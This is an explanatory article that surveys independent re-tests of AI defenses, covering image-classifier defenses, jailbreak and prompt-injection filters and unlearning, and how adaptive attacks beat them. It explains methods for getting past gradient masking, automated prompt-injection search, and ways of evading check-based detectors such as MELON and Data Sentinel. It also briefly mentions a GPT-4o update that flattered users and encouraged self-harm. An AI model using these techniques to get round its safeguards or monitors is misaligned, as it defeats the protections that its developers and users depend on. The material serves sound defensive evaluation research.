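# AI defenses that passed their authors' tests and failed independent attacks

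## How defenses are scored and what an adaptive attack is

A defense for an AI model is a change to the model, or to the software around it, meant to keep people from making the model misbehave. It might stop an image classifier from mislabelling a doctored photograph, or a chatbot from explaining how to build a weapon. Researchers who propose a defense nearly always publish a test of it, and they usually choose the attacks, run them and score the results themselves. Other researchers have since attacked many of these defenses with methods designed to break them, and the defenses have often scored far below their published results.

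Meta SecAlign's developers trained a language model to ignore prompt injections, which are instructions that an outsider plants in an email or web page for the model to read. They reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time on AgentDojo, a public set of tasks for models that use software tools. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested the defense in the same setting with a search procedure that kept rewriting the injected text based on earlier attempts. Their attacks succeeded 96% of the time.

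### The terms

A defense is author-evaluated if its reported strength comes from tests that its proposers designed, ran and scored. An independent re-evaluation is a test of a published defense by anyone else. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defenses, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) counted about one paper that re-tested earlier defenses for every ten that proposed new ones.

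Testing a defense requires a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, what the attacker knows, and what actions and resources the attacker may use. For image classifiers, the attacker may usually change each pixel only by a small amount, commonly 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, and succeeds if the classifier then gives a wrong label. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Without such a limit, an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog and claim success. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack outside a defense's stated threat model may be well worth knowing about but does not refute the claim made for the defense.

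A static attack, such as AgentDojo's ready-made injections, is a fixed set of inputs or settings that testers reuse unchanged against every defense. An adaptive attack is one that someone designs after the defense is final, knowing how the defense works.

Attack success rate is the share of attempts or test items on which an attack produces the behavior the defense is meant to prevent. Robust accuracy, the usual score for classifiers, is the share of inputs the model still labels correctly under attack.

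Much of the current dispute concerns open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and change. Someone with a copy can switch off any filter around the model. They can also tamper with the model, which means changing its weights or internal activations to remove a safeguard, most often through fine-tuning (further training on new examples). Tamper resistance is the amount of effort this takes. It is always a matter of degree, because enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*).

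A misjudgment about an open-weight model is also hard to correct. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It can't do that with its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues say is downloaded more than 3 million times a month.

Unlearning is training meant to remove chosen knowledge or abilities from a finished model, so that even a user who gets past its refusals can't obtain them. Researchers often measure it with WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses scores about 25%. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced both the test and an unlearning method. In the paper's own tests, the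 method lowered the score of Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions, close to the score for guessing, while its score on a broad exam of general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

### Why a test can refute robustness but never establish it

One successful attack shows that a defense fails, but surviving any number of attacks doesn't prove that it holds. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe this as a difference in workload, since the critic has to find only one attack that works and the defender has to rule out all of them. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, traces it to security claims being about the future. A system with no known flaw may be sound, or it may have a flaw that nobody has found yet.

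Herley's argument also applies to critics. No observation can disprove a prediction that a defense will someday be broken, because the prediction has no deadline. If the threat model states a budget, both sides can at least make claims that a test could disprove.

Running more random trials does not help much. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A tester who tries a million random cases has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, but an attacker chooses cases deliberately.

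A defense should therefore be scored by its worst result on each input across all the attacks the threat model allows. An image counts as safe only if no allowed attack makes the classifier mislabel it. Testers can't run every allowed attack, so they run a few and must choose how to combine the results. The table below shows invented results for three attacks on four inputs, and each cell shows whether the classifier still gave the right label.

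| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | wrong | wrong | right | right | 50% |
| Attack B | right | right | wrong | right | 75% |
| Attack C | wrong | right | right | right | 75% |
| Best attack for each input | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | 25% |

The average robust accuracy over the three attacks is 67%, the expected result against an attacker who picks one at random. Against A, the best single attack, it is 50%. But an attacker who fails with A on input 3 can then try B. If the attacker uses whichever attack works on each input, only input 4 survives, so robust accuracy is 25%.

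Even 25% is only an upper bound. A new attack D might turn the last "right" in the bottom row into a "wrong", which would lower the figure. No new attack can raise the figure, because the attacks that already worked still work.

Let s(a, x) be 1 if the classifier still labels input x correctly under attack a, and 0 if it does not. True robust accuracy is the average over all inputs x of the minimum of s(a, x) over every allowed attack a. A tester takes that minimum over only a handful of attacks, and the minimum over a subset is never smaller than the minimum over the full set, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. For attack success rates, the highest rate anyone has reached on the same test items is a lower bound on the true rate.

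Real results can vary as widely as the invented ones. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran four attacks on an image classifier for which Xiao and colleagues had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. One attack left 79% of the images correctly labelled, the same share as with no attack. The others left 40%, 32% and 20%. The average of the four is 43%, which would have looked like a modest correction to the reported figure. Croce and Hein instead counted an image as lost if any of the four attacks succeeded on it, which left 18.5%.

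A mathematical proof can set a lower bound on a classifier's accuracy under attack, which attacks cannot do. One classifier of handwritten digits kept 93.96% accuracy under Croce and Hein's attacks, and a proof guaranteed at least 93.32%, so the true figure lies between the two. Such proofs cover only the inputs that somebody has checked. Carlini and colleagues note that they also tend to require a network designed with the proof in mind.

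### Kerckhoffs's principle and the advantage of moving second

The assumption that the attacker knows the defense comes from cryptography. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) translates one of them as requiring a system that "can be stolen by the enemy without causing trouble", so that only the key has to stay secret. Claude Shannon later shortened the rule to "the enemy knows the system".

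Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning, with the same allowance for keys. A defender may keep something secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and nobody can work it out by querying the system. Random numbers generated anew for each input meet both conditions. A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, since an attacker can subtract the expected output from the observed one to recover the vector.

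Nasr and colleagues measured how much knowing a defense's design helps an attacker, using MELON, a defense against prompt injection. MELON runs the model a second time with a dummy request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the model takes any of the same actions again. An automated search given no information about this scheme succeeded in 76% of attempts. With full knowledge of the scheme, the success rate was 95%.

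An adaptive attacker has an advantage because the defender commits to a design first and the attacker then looks for its weaknesses. In a static test, the attacks already exist when the defender starts work, so the defender can adjust the design, perhaps unintentionally, until those attacks fail. Some defenders train their models on the known attacks. Carlini and colleagues therefore consider a test against non-adaptive attacks necessary but "of very limited utility".

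This standard is demanding, but it leaves out how hard a defense is to break, which a defender may reasonably care about. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power and did not set out to measure that difficulty. They also grant that filters that fail against a determined attacker still stop some careless ones. The dispute over tamper resistance is about how much effort a break takes, so a re-test that reports only success or failure is less informative there than it would be for a classifier.

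### Attack, measurement and reporting

When researchers test their own defense, the result depends on which attack they ran, how they measured whether it worked, and how they summarized many runs in a few numbers. A fault in any of these can make a weak defense look strong.

An attack may fail because the defense is good or because the tester applied the attack badly, and the two look the same in a table of results. Most attacks on image classifiers use the gradient, which shows which small changes to the input would most increase the model's error. Some defenses distort the gradient, which is called gradient masking. The attack then fails, even though inputs that fool the model still exist and can be found in other ways. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) found gradient masking in Sabre, a defense that a leading security conference had accepted. A bug in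 Sabre's own evaluation code had caused the masking, and after Carlini corrected one line, robust accuracy fell to 0%.

Tests can overstate the success of an attack as well as that of a defense. Researchers who test chatbots often let another model decide whether an answer is harmful, and an attack may fool that grader without getting anything harmful out of the target. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand for this reason. Tampering can also look more successful than it is, because a clumsy attack can leave a model that agrees to every request but is too damaged to help with any of them. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a common test suite for tampering, therefore reports the most harmful result among attacks that lower the model's score on a general exam by no more than a tenth.

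Scoring can also err in the defender's favor. A model that answers a WMDP question wrongly may still hold the knowledge. Li and colleagues tested for this by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read the right answer from the model's internal activations. The probe did only slightly better than chance. This is decent evidence that the knowledge isn't hidden in a form that a simple classifier can read, but it is little evidence about whether fine-tuning could restore it.

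Authors choose which of several defensible numbers to report. An author could truthfully report 67%, 50% or 25% from the invented table, provided that the caption named the method. Work on tampering lacks even a common metric. Hossain and colleagues compared the evaluations in four papers that proposed defenses, and none of the three safety metrics in their comparison appeared in more than one paper.

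They also cite Casper and colleagues, who found that authors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps (a step is one small update of the weights), while the best defenses withstand only several hundred when outsiders test them. Attacks, threat models and metrics differ from paper to paper, so we can't tell from the gap alone how much is due to weak attacks and how much to the way authors measured or reported the results.

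Tests of hazardous knowledge often add private grading, in which the testers withhold the questions, the model's answers, the rubric or the grader. They do this because a good set of questions and answers about weapons could help someone build one. For the same reason, Li and colleagues filled WMDP with questions that only border on the most dangerous material, and withheld 122 biosecurity questions that contained sensitive information.

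## Mass re-tests of image-classifier defenses

Image classification has the longest record of independent re-evaluation. Its researchers use the same data sets, limits on pixel changes and score, so one group can test many defenses in the same way. Most use MNIST, 70,000 small gray images of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, 60,000 small color pictures of ten kinds of object. Some use ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs. Between 2017 and 2020, four studies re-tested defenses in batches, mostly on these data sets.

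### Ten detectors in 2017

Early defenses tried to label doctored images correctly, and most failed. Several groups then tried to detect such images so the system could reject them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested the ten detectors from the first seven papers that took this approach.

They tried the detectors against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. The least informed attacker doesn't know that a detector exists and attacks the classifier alone. The best informed has the detector's parameters. An attacker in between knows the type of detector but has to train a copy, hoping that images that fool the copy will also fool the original.

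Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their authors believed, even against the uninformed attacker. Some authors had tested only with quick, simple attacks. One detector, which reads the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of the images from such attacks. Carlini and Wagner then used a stronger attack that still was not designed to avoid detection. The best copy of the detector they could train caught 81% of those images and also flagged 28% of ordinary ones.

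The fully informed attacker evaded all ten detectors. Carlini and Wagner treated the classifier and the detector as one system and searched for images that fooled both. One detector, tested on images of digits, had caught 98.5% of the uninformed attacker's images. The informed attack evaded it every time and increased the average change to the image by only 10%.

Another detector relied on a statistical difference between real and doctored digits. The difference came from the way MNIST's makers had centered each digit in a larger square. The border pixels of a real image are therefore nearly always exactly zero, while the usual attacks leave faint marks there. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10. Even on MNIST, an attacker could avoid detection by changing only the parts of the image that the detector ignored.

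The best of the ten defenses switches off random parts of the network, classifies the image many times and flags it if the answers vary. It still caught 60% of the images in Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack, and had they stopped there, they would have reported a fairly good detector. Instead, they worked out why the search was failing and redesigned it, and the new attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it needed changes about five times as large, though a person still couldn't see them. They called this the only defense that was "not completely broken".

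Seven of the ten detectors had no public code, and their authors did not supply any on request, so Carlini and Wagner rebuilt them. A rebuilt detector may be worse than the original, but this is less of a concern for the several copies that matched the published results on simple attacks.

### Obfuscated gradients

In 2018 Athalye and colleagues found a common reason why defenses pass their authors' tests. They examined all nine papers accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the model but offered no proof. Seven of the nine relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking in which the defense's design spoils the gradient.

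The standard attack uses the gradient to guide a search. It moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the error, trims the changes to stay within the limit, and repeats. If the gradient is missing or misleading, the search stalls or moves in unhelpful directions.

Thermometer encoding, one of the nine defenses, replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. If an attack raises the brightness to 0.67, the row stays the same, and so does the network's output. The gradient that attacks use to find errors is therefore zero. But raising the brightness from 0.69 to 0.71 changes the seventh digit to a one, and enough such changes across an image can still produce a wrong label.

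The defense's developers knew that the ordinary search would fail, so they built a special attack for their encoding, which left the classifier with 50% robust accuracy. Athalye and colleagues kept the real encoding when they computed the classifier's answers, but replaced its staircase with a smooth ramp when they computed the gradient. This gradient is slightly wrong but good enough over many steps, and their attack reduced robust accuracy to 0%.

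Randomness can also make a gradient unreliable. Another of the nine defenses resizes and pads each image at random before classifying it, so an attack that works for one random choice may fail for the next. Its authors attacked small sets of random choices, which reduced accuracy to 32.8%, and dismissed a broader attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random choices, and accuracy fell to 0%. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten of ten trials.

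A third cause is very long computation. PixelDefend uses a generative model to clean each image before classification, and a gradient passed back through those steps tends to become extremely small or extremely large. Its authors therefore thought an attack on the whole system impractical, and reported 46% robust accuracy. The re-test used an approximate gradient that bypassed the cleaning steps and reduced robust accuracy to 9%.

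Athalye and colleagues list five symptoms of a spoiled gradient. Each is a result that should not occur if the attack is working properly:

- An attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many.
- An attacker who can't see inside the model does better than one who can.
- An attack with no limit on pixel changes still fails on some images, although it could replace the whole picture.
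- Random changes to the image turn up errors that the gradient search missed.
- Raising the limit on pixel changes does not raise the success rate.

The thermometer authors' own results showed the second symptom. Their strongest version kept 80% accuracy against their direct attack but only 67% against images they had made by attacking a different model. Readers can check for the same pattern in any paper that reports both kinds of attack, though Athalye and colleagues caution that their list of symptoms may not catch every case.

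Their attacks broke six of the seven defenses completely, cutting accuracy to 0% for four of them and to 5% and 9% for the other two. The seventh, Defense-GAN, kept 55% accuracy on MNIST. One of the six was a method for recognizing doctored images. Its authors said they had not intended it as a defense, although they had argued that it was hard to evade.

### Thirteen defenses, most with adaptive tests

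Defense authors responded to these results by testing more carefully. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues estimate that almost no defenses had faced adaptive attacks from their own authors in 2017, about a third had in 2018, and nearly all had by 2020. The researchers chose thirteen defenses from three leading conferences to see whether better tests had produced better defenses. When two defenses shared the same idea, they included only one. Twelve of the thirteen protected image classifiers, and the other protected speech recognition. Three of the thirteen papers lacked a real adaptive test.

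Tramèr and colleagues got around all thirteen. They sent their results to the defenses' authors, and the authors of twelve replied and confirmed them.

One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, is designed to disrupt the gradient. Each layer of the network keeps only its k strongest signals and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which signals are strongest, so the network's output changes abruptly. Xiao and colleagues, who designed the defense, argued that this instability would stop gradient attacks from finding small harmful changes. They reported 50.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the version also trained on attacked images.

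They supported the figure with short gradient attacks and with transfer attacks, which search for harmful images on a separately trained copy of the network. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so a transfer attack can't disprove a claim of about 50% or lower.

The re-test began with a plot of the model's error around ordinary images, which showed small plateaus separated by sudden drops. The gradient at any point describes only the plateau there and does not reflect the drop next to it. The attack therefore averaged the gradient over many random points around the image, which smoothed out the plateaus and revealed the overall slope. Robust accuracy fell from 50.0% to 0.16%. Training on attacked images gives an ordinary network more than 40% robust accuracy, so the defense had removed protection that the network would otherwise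 have had.

The table below gives the results for six of the thirteen defenses. The limits on pixel changes differ between some rows, so the figures are best compared within a row.

| Defense | How it works | Robust accuracy, authors' attacks | Robust accuracy, re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | Keeps only the strongest signals in each layer | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | Combines many networks, each trained on a different yes-or-no task | 57% | under 5% |
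| Ensemble diversity | Trains several networks to differ in their lower-ranked guesses | 48% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | Blends the image with random others before classifying it | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net, trained on attacked images | Deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Trains a separate detector for each label | 55% | 37% |

The authors' attacks failed for ordinary reasons. For ensemble diversity, they used a suitable attack but stopped it too early. Larger steps alone cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, running the attack for longer cut it to 10%, and repeating the attack cut it to 7%. A second attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and works back toward the original, fooled the classifier on the remaining images. For asymmetrical adversarial training, the authors' attack had a flawed objective. It could spend effort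 raising the scores of several detectors, when an attacker has to fool only the detector for the label that the classifier chooses. Tramèr and colleagues had at first expected this defense to hold, because its authors seemed to have done everything right.

Other authors reused an attack that had broken an earlier defense but did not adapt it enough to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break any of the thirteen defenses, and they describe the problem as "methodological rather than technical". The word "adaptive" in a paper's evaluation section therefore shows that the authors considered an informed attacker, but not that they attacked as hard as an outsider would.

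The last three rows are partial breaks. Mixup inference protected a model that already kept 42.5% accuracy without it, and the re-test reduced its contribution from about 15 percentage points to little more than one. ME-Net and asymmetrical adversarial training both did worse than plain training on attacked images. However, ME-Net's classifier, which was trained without any attacked images, kept about 10% accuracy when Tramèr and colleagues attacked it without the rest of the defense. This supports part of the idea behind ME-Net, that training on damaged and reconstructed images helps a network learn somewhat more robust features.

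### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Tramèr and colleagues designed each attack by hand, which takes expert time for every defense. Croce and Hein wanted a test that anyone could run without adjusting it. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and takes the defense's worst result on each image. Two of the attacks follow the gradient and adjust their step size automatically. Another searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The last tries random changes and keeps those that help the attack, so gradient masking doesn't affect it.

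The two gradient attacks differ in how they measure the model's error. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by 1,000 changes no labels, because the highest score stays the highest. But it raises the network's confidence so much that the gradient of the usual error measure rounds to zero. Croce and Hein therefore gave one attack a measure that ignores the scale of the scores. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, the attack with the usual measure left 79.7% of images correctly labelled, and the attack with the new one left 41.2%. The classifier's authors had reported 43.2%, so their own test had been fairly good.

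Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on models from 35 papers at recent conferences. Some authors did not answer their requests or couldn't supply a model or code, so the sample leans toward authors who were willing to share. Among 49 models without a random component, robust accuracy was lower than reported for all but one, which scored 0.03 points higher. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8. The worst case was an MNIST classifier that fell from 64.25% to 0%. All nine results for randomized defenses were also lower than reported, seven by more than 10 points.

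Nearly every author had overstated robustness, but most had done so by a modest amount. Many of these authors had trained on attacked images, and their figures typically fell by 2 to 6 points. On average, AutoAttack needs about as much computing as the authors had used for their own tests, so the amount of computing required doesn't explain the larger gaps.

AutoAttack is a fixed attack, so it can miss weaknesses that a tailored one finds. It reduced the accuracy of k-Winners-Take-All to 18.5%, while Tramèr and colleagues reduced it to 0.16%. The two studies shared four defenses, and on two of them AutoAttack only partly succeeded while the tailored attacks broke the defense completely. AutoAttack also can't run directly on many defenses that reject suspicious images instead of labelling them. Tramèr and colleagues also object that for any fixed attack, someone can build a weak defense that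 blocks it. Croce and Hein themselves present AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defense.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce and others introduced in 2020, applies this minimum test to every model it lists. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that it covered more than 120 models by 2022. For each model, the leaderboard gives the accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy known under any attack.

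The leaderboard tests every model with the same attacks, so readers can compare defenses directly. Before, a defense tested with a weak attack could appear to beat one tested with a strong attack. If someone later finds a better attack on a model, the leaderboard can record the result as the second figure. Like any static test, AutoAttack has the weakness that designers know it in advance. The second figure corrects for this only if someone attacks that particular model.

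### The defenses that held

Two of the nine defenses that Athalye and colleagues tested kept the robustness their authors had reported, and both used adversarial training. In this method, the designers attack the model at each training step by searching for image changes that make it fail, then adjust the weights so that it labels the changed images correctly.

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimize the average error L(x, y; θ) over images x with labels y. Adversarial training instead minimizes the average worst-case error, which for each image is the maximum of L(x + δ, y; θ) over all changes δ within the limit. Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so Madry and colleagues, who proposed the stronger of the two surviving defenses, approximated it with the same many-step gradient search that attackers use.

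Athalye and colleagues' attacks left this model with 47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which did not contradict its authors' claims. Its authors had also checked for all five symptoms on the list. The claim for the second surviving defense was much smaller, 16% at half the usual limit on pixel changes, and the re-test left it with 15%. When Croce and Hein re-tested Madry and colleagues' approach in 2020, AutoAttack left it with 44.0%, 3 points below the reported figure. The most robust models in their study all used some variant of adversarial training. The best on CIFAR-10, which was also trained on extra data, kept 59.5%.

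Outsiders roughly confirmed the accuracy reported for these defenses under attack, but that accuracy is not high. An attacker could still make Madry and colleagues' model mislabel more than half of the test images with changes that people would hardly notice. The protection also lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. That model labelled 87% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with about 95% for a standard network. On ImageNet, an adversarially trained model in Croce and Hein's study labelled 63.4% of ordinary photographs correctly and 27.6% under attack, with the attacker's changes limited to half the size usually allowed for CIFAR-10.

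Training is also slow because every step includes an attack, and early researchers had trouble making it work on ImageNet. Protection against one kind of change carries over poorly to others. A model trained to resist small changes to every pixel may fail if the attacker makes a large change to a few pixels.

A defense's robustness also depends on the attack used during training. The designers of thermometer encoding combined it with adversarial training, but they used a custom attack that was too weak, and the defense kept 30% accuracy in the re-test. Adversarial training without the encoding does better. ME-Net had the same problem. A model doesn't learn to avoid errors that the training attack can't find, and a similar attack used as the final test will miss them too.

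Certified defenses come with a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the label. In randomized smoothing, for example, the system adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies them all and returns the most common label. If that label wins by a large enough margin, a theorem guarantees that it would win for every image within a certain distance of the original. More noise can extend the guarantee to larger changes, but it makes the images harder to classify. Each answer also takes many runs of the network.

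The proofs are also limited to small changes. Croce and Hein judged in 2020 that provable defenses, including smoothing, could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 when the permitted changes were large. But on the easier MNIST digits, the classifier with the 93.32% guarantee best withstood their attacks.

### AI agents as testers, and the position in 2026

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that no automated tool would be able to evaluate defenses comprehensively, and that people had to design adaptive attacks by hand. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues tested how much of this work AI agents could do. An agent may receive the paper describing a defense, the defense's code, a limit on pixel changes and 1,000 images. It has to return altered images that the defended classifier mislabels.

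The researchers filtered more than 600,000 papers down to 211 that clearly proposed different image defenses and had public code. They spent a few hours trying to run each one, but most failed, usually because the code relied on outdated software or lacked instructions. That left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. An outsider who wanted to check one of the other papers would have had to repair its code first, though the researchers don't suggest that those papers were wrong. For comparison, they added 24 defenses that the makers of a training course had rewritten to be easy to read.

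Under the benchmark's definition, an agent breaks a defense if it cuts the classifier's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on unaltered images. In the first version, from March 2025, the best agent on real research code broke 11 of 51 defenses, or 21%. Carlini and colleagues had split the work into four stages to see where agents failed. That agent got 31 of the defenses running in the required form and obtained a usable gradient for 22. Its one-step attack worked on 13, and its full attack on 11. When a defense obfuscated the gradient, the agents never found the fix. They also failed on all 16 defenses written for an old version of one programming library, because they kept calling functions that version lacked.

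Scores on *AutoAdvExBench* rose quickly, and by July 2025, when Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) published a newer version, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 could break 30% of the real-world defenses by itself. The best combination of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the rewritten ones. The rewritten code implements defenses from the same literature, so much of the gap comes from the messiness of the original code rather than from stronger protection. The July figures are more than a year old, and agents have since gone further in a related field. In *Claudini* (2026), agents devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 published ones.

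An agent can score a break in this benchmark even if the original paper's claim was true. If an author honestly reported 30% robust accuracy for a classifier that gets 90% of ordinary images right, an agent that lowered its accuracy to the same 30% would score a break. Carlini and colleagues also warn that they may have run some defenses with poor settings, so a successful attack does not refute the original paper. The benchmark gives better evidence of what re-testing costs. In the March version, an attempt cost between about $0.50 and $4 per defense, so authors and reviewers could afford to run one on every new paper.

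Image defenses have become more important in practice. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) point out that people now ask chatbots to check news photographs, compare products and judge whether a picture breaks a platform's rules. A doctored image can make the model answer confidently about something the user doesn't see. In one of their examples, a model described a drug that can cause birth defects as safe to take during pregnancy.

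Zhang and colleagues used existing attack methods to find pixel changes that fooled publicly available image models, then sent the altered pictures to commercial systems whose weights they could not see, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2. In hundreds of attempts to disguise a person's identity or get past a filter for sexual content, the attacks succeeded 22% to 100% of the time across six models. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't help, because the model misidentifies what the image shows and then responds as it should to an image of that kind.

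They call visual robustness a practical safety problem that is "still largely unsolved". Their experiments show that keeping the weights secret gave deployed products little protection against an attack that researchers have known for about a decade. The experiments tested the products as companies had deployed them, so the results do not show that adversarial training would fail in the same systems.

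## Re-tests of jailbreak and prompt-injection defenses

Defenses for chatbots and AI agents address jailbreaks as well as prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user, rather than an outsider, tries to make the model do something its developer has forbidden. Defenses against both are harder to test than defenses against image attacks, because an attacker can write any text and researchers have no method for searching possible texts as reliably as they can search possible images using the gradient.

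Many defense authors have resorted to testing against lists of attacks that worked on earlier models. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than the testing of image defenses a decade earlier. They released re-tests of twelve defenses in October 2025 and published them at USENIX Security, a leading security conference, in 2026. An earlier, smaller re-test had similar results. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), Zhan and colleagues got past eight published prompt-injection defenses, each more than half the time.

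### Four families of defense, four kinds of attacker

The twelve defenses fall into four families. Prompting defenses add text that reminds the model of its real task or rules. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from the rest, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds wording that an automated search tuned to block known jailbreaks. Training defenses (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign) fine-tune the model on examples of attacks, in the hope that it will also resist new ones.

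Filters are separate models that check the main model's inputs or outputs and block anything that looks like an attack. Nasr and colleagues tested four filters, namely Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The last family of defenses, Data Sentinel and MELON, relies on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. Data Sentinel prompts a second model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the untrusted text. If the model doesn't repeat the word, the text probably contains instructions that the model followed instead.

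All four kinds of attacker repeatedly propose a text, test it, keep the promising attempts and revise them. The gradient attacker uses the model's internals to decide which words to swap. The reinforcement-learning attacker is a language model whose weights change as it learns which attempts score well. It read the methods section of each defense's paper and had 32 sessions of five tries for each test item.

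The search attacker keeps a pool of earlier attempts and uses a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to improve on them. A second model scores each attempt from 1 to 10, and the search stops after 800 queries. The human attackers were more than 500 people in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. Nasr and colleagues tested each defense only against the attackers they expected to do best.

### What the re-tests found

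The reinforcement-learning attacker broke Circuit Breakers on 100% of HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, by changing only the prompt. Attacks that change the model's weights are a separate test of the same defense. Against RPO, the same kind of attacker succeeded 98% of the time and the gradient attacker 96%. In StruQ's test, the attacker tries to make the model print a fixed phrase instead of doing its task, and it succeeded in every case.

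Nasr and colleagues tested most of the prompt-injection defenses on AgentDojo, using up to 80 pairs, each made up of a user's task and an attacker's goal. The table shows how often attacks succeeded on three models, with and without an added defense. Meta SecAlign is listed as a model because it is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with the defense trained in. The fixed attack is one of AgentDojo's ready-made injections.

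| Added defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | Meta SecAlign, fixed attack | Meta SecAlign, search | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 5% | 96% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 1% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 4% | 99% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 6% | 94% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 64% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 4% | 95% | 75% |
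| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 4% | 82% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 84% | 71% |

Nasr and colleagues ran the fixed attack themselves, so those columns show their results rather than the ones the defenses' developers published. For example, Meta SecAlign's developers had reported 2%, where the re-test found 5%. Attack success rates against prompting defenses went from as low as 1% to above 95%. The 1% was measured with Spotlighting added to Meta SecAlign, which already kept the fixed attack to 5%, so Spotlighting accounts for little of the low rate. On Gemini, Spotlighting lowered the rate only from 30% to 28%.

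The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defense, so a defense that did nothing would have received a perfect score in a test using that model and attack. The search attacker succeeded against the undefended model 75% of the time.

PIGuard held up best among the filters, with attacks on Gemini succeeding 71% of the time, but it also blocked so much legitimate work that Gemini completed only 39% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, down from 74% without a filter. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep this partial resistance if tuned to raise fewer false alarms. Several defenses seemed to help GPT-5 Mini, with Spotlighting lowering the attack success rate from 75% to 47%. But the search was run only once per case, and its results vary a good deal from run to run.

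On Llama 3.3 70B, the attacker that knew MELON's design raised the attack success rate from 76% to 95%. It wrote injections that behave differently in the defense's two runs, so the second run no longer repeats the suspicious action.

Data Sentinel has a similar weakness. Its hidden test and the untrusted text go into the same prompt, so an attacker can write the text to react to the test. Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, found this by analyzing the design, and their attack cut a near-perfect detection rate to as little as 1.5%. Data Sentinel's developers had trained the detector to be especially easy to distract, which also made it easier to steer. Nasr and colleagues' automated attacker bypassed the same defense in every case. Because the two groups used different methods, a mistake in either test is a less likely explanation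 for the defense's failure.

### People against automated search

In the contest, participants tried to hijack an agent while watching its reasoning and tool calls. Nobody told them whether a defense was in place. They beat every challenge and made 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON.

The contest and the automated search had 29 scenarios in common. At least one participant succeeded in each of them, while the search succeeded in 69%. Much of the human advantage came from the number of participants, who made separate attempts while the search had a single run. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two.

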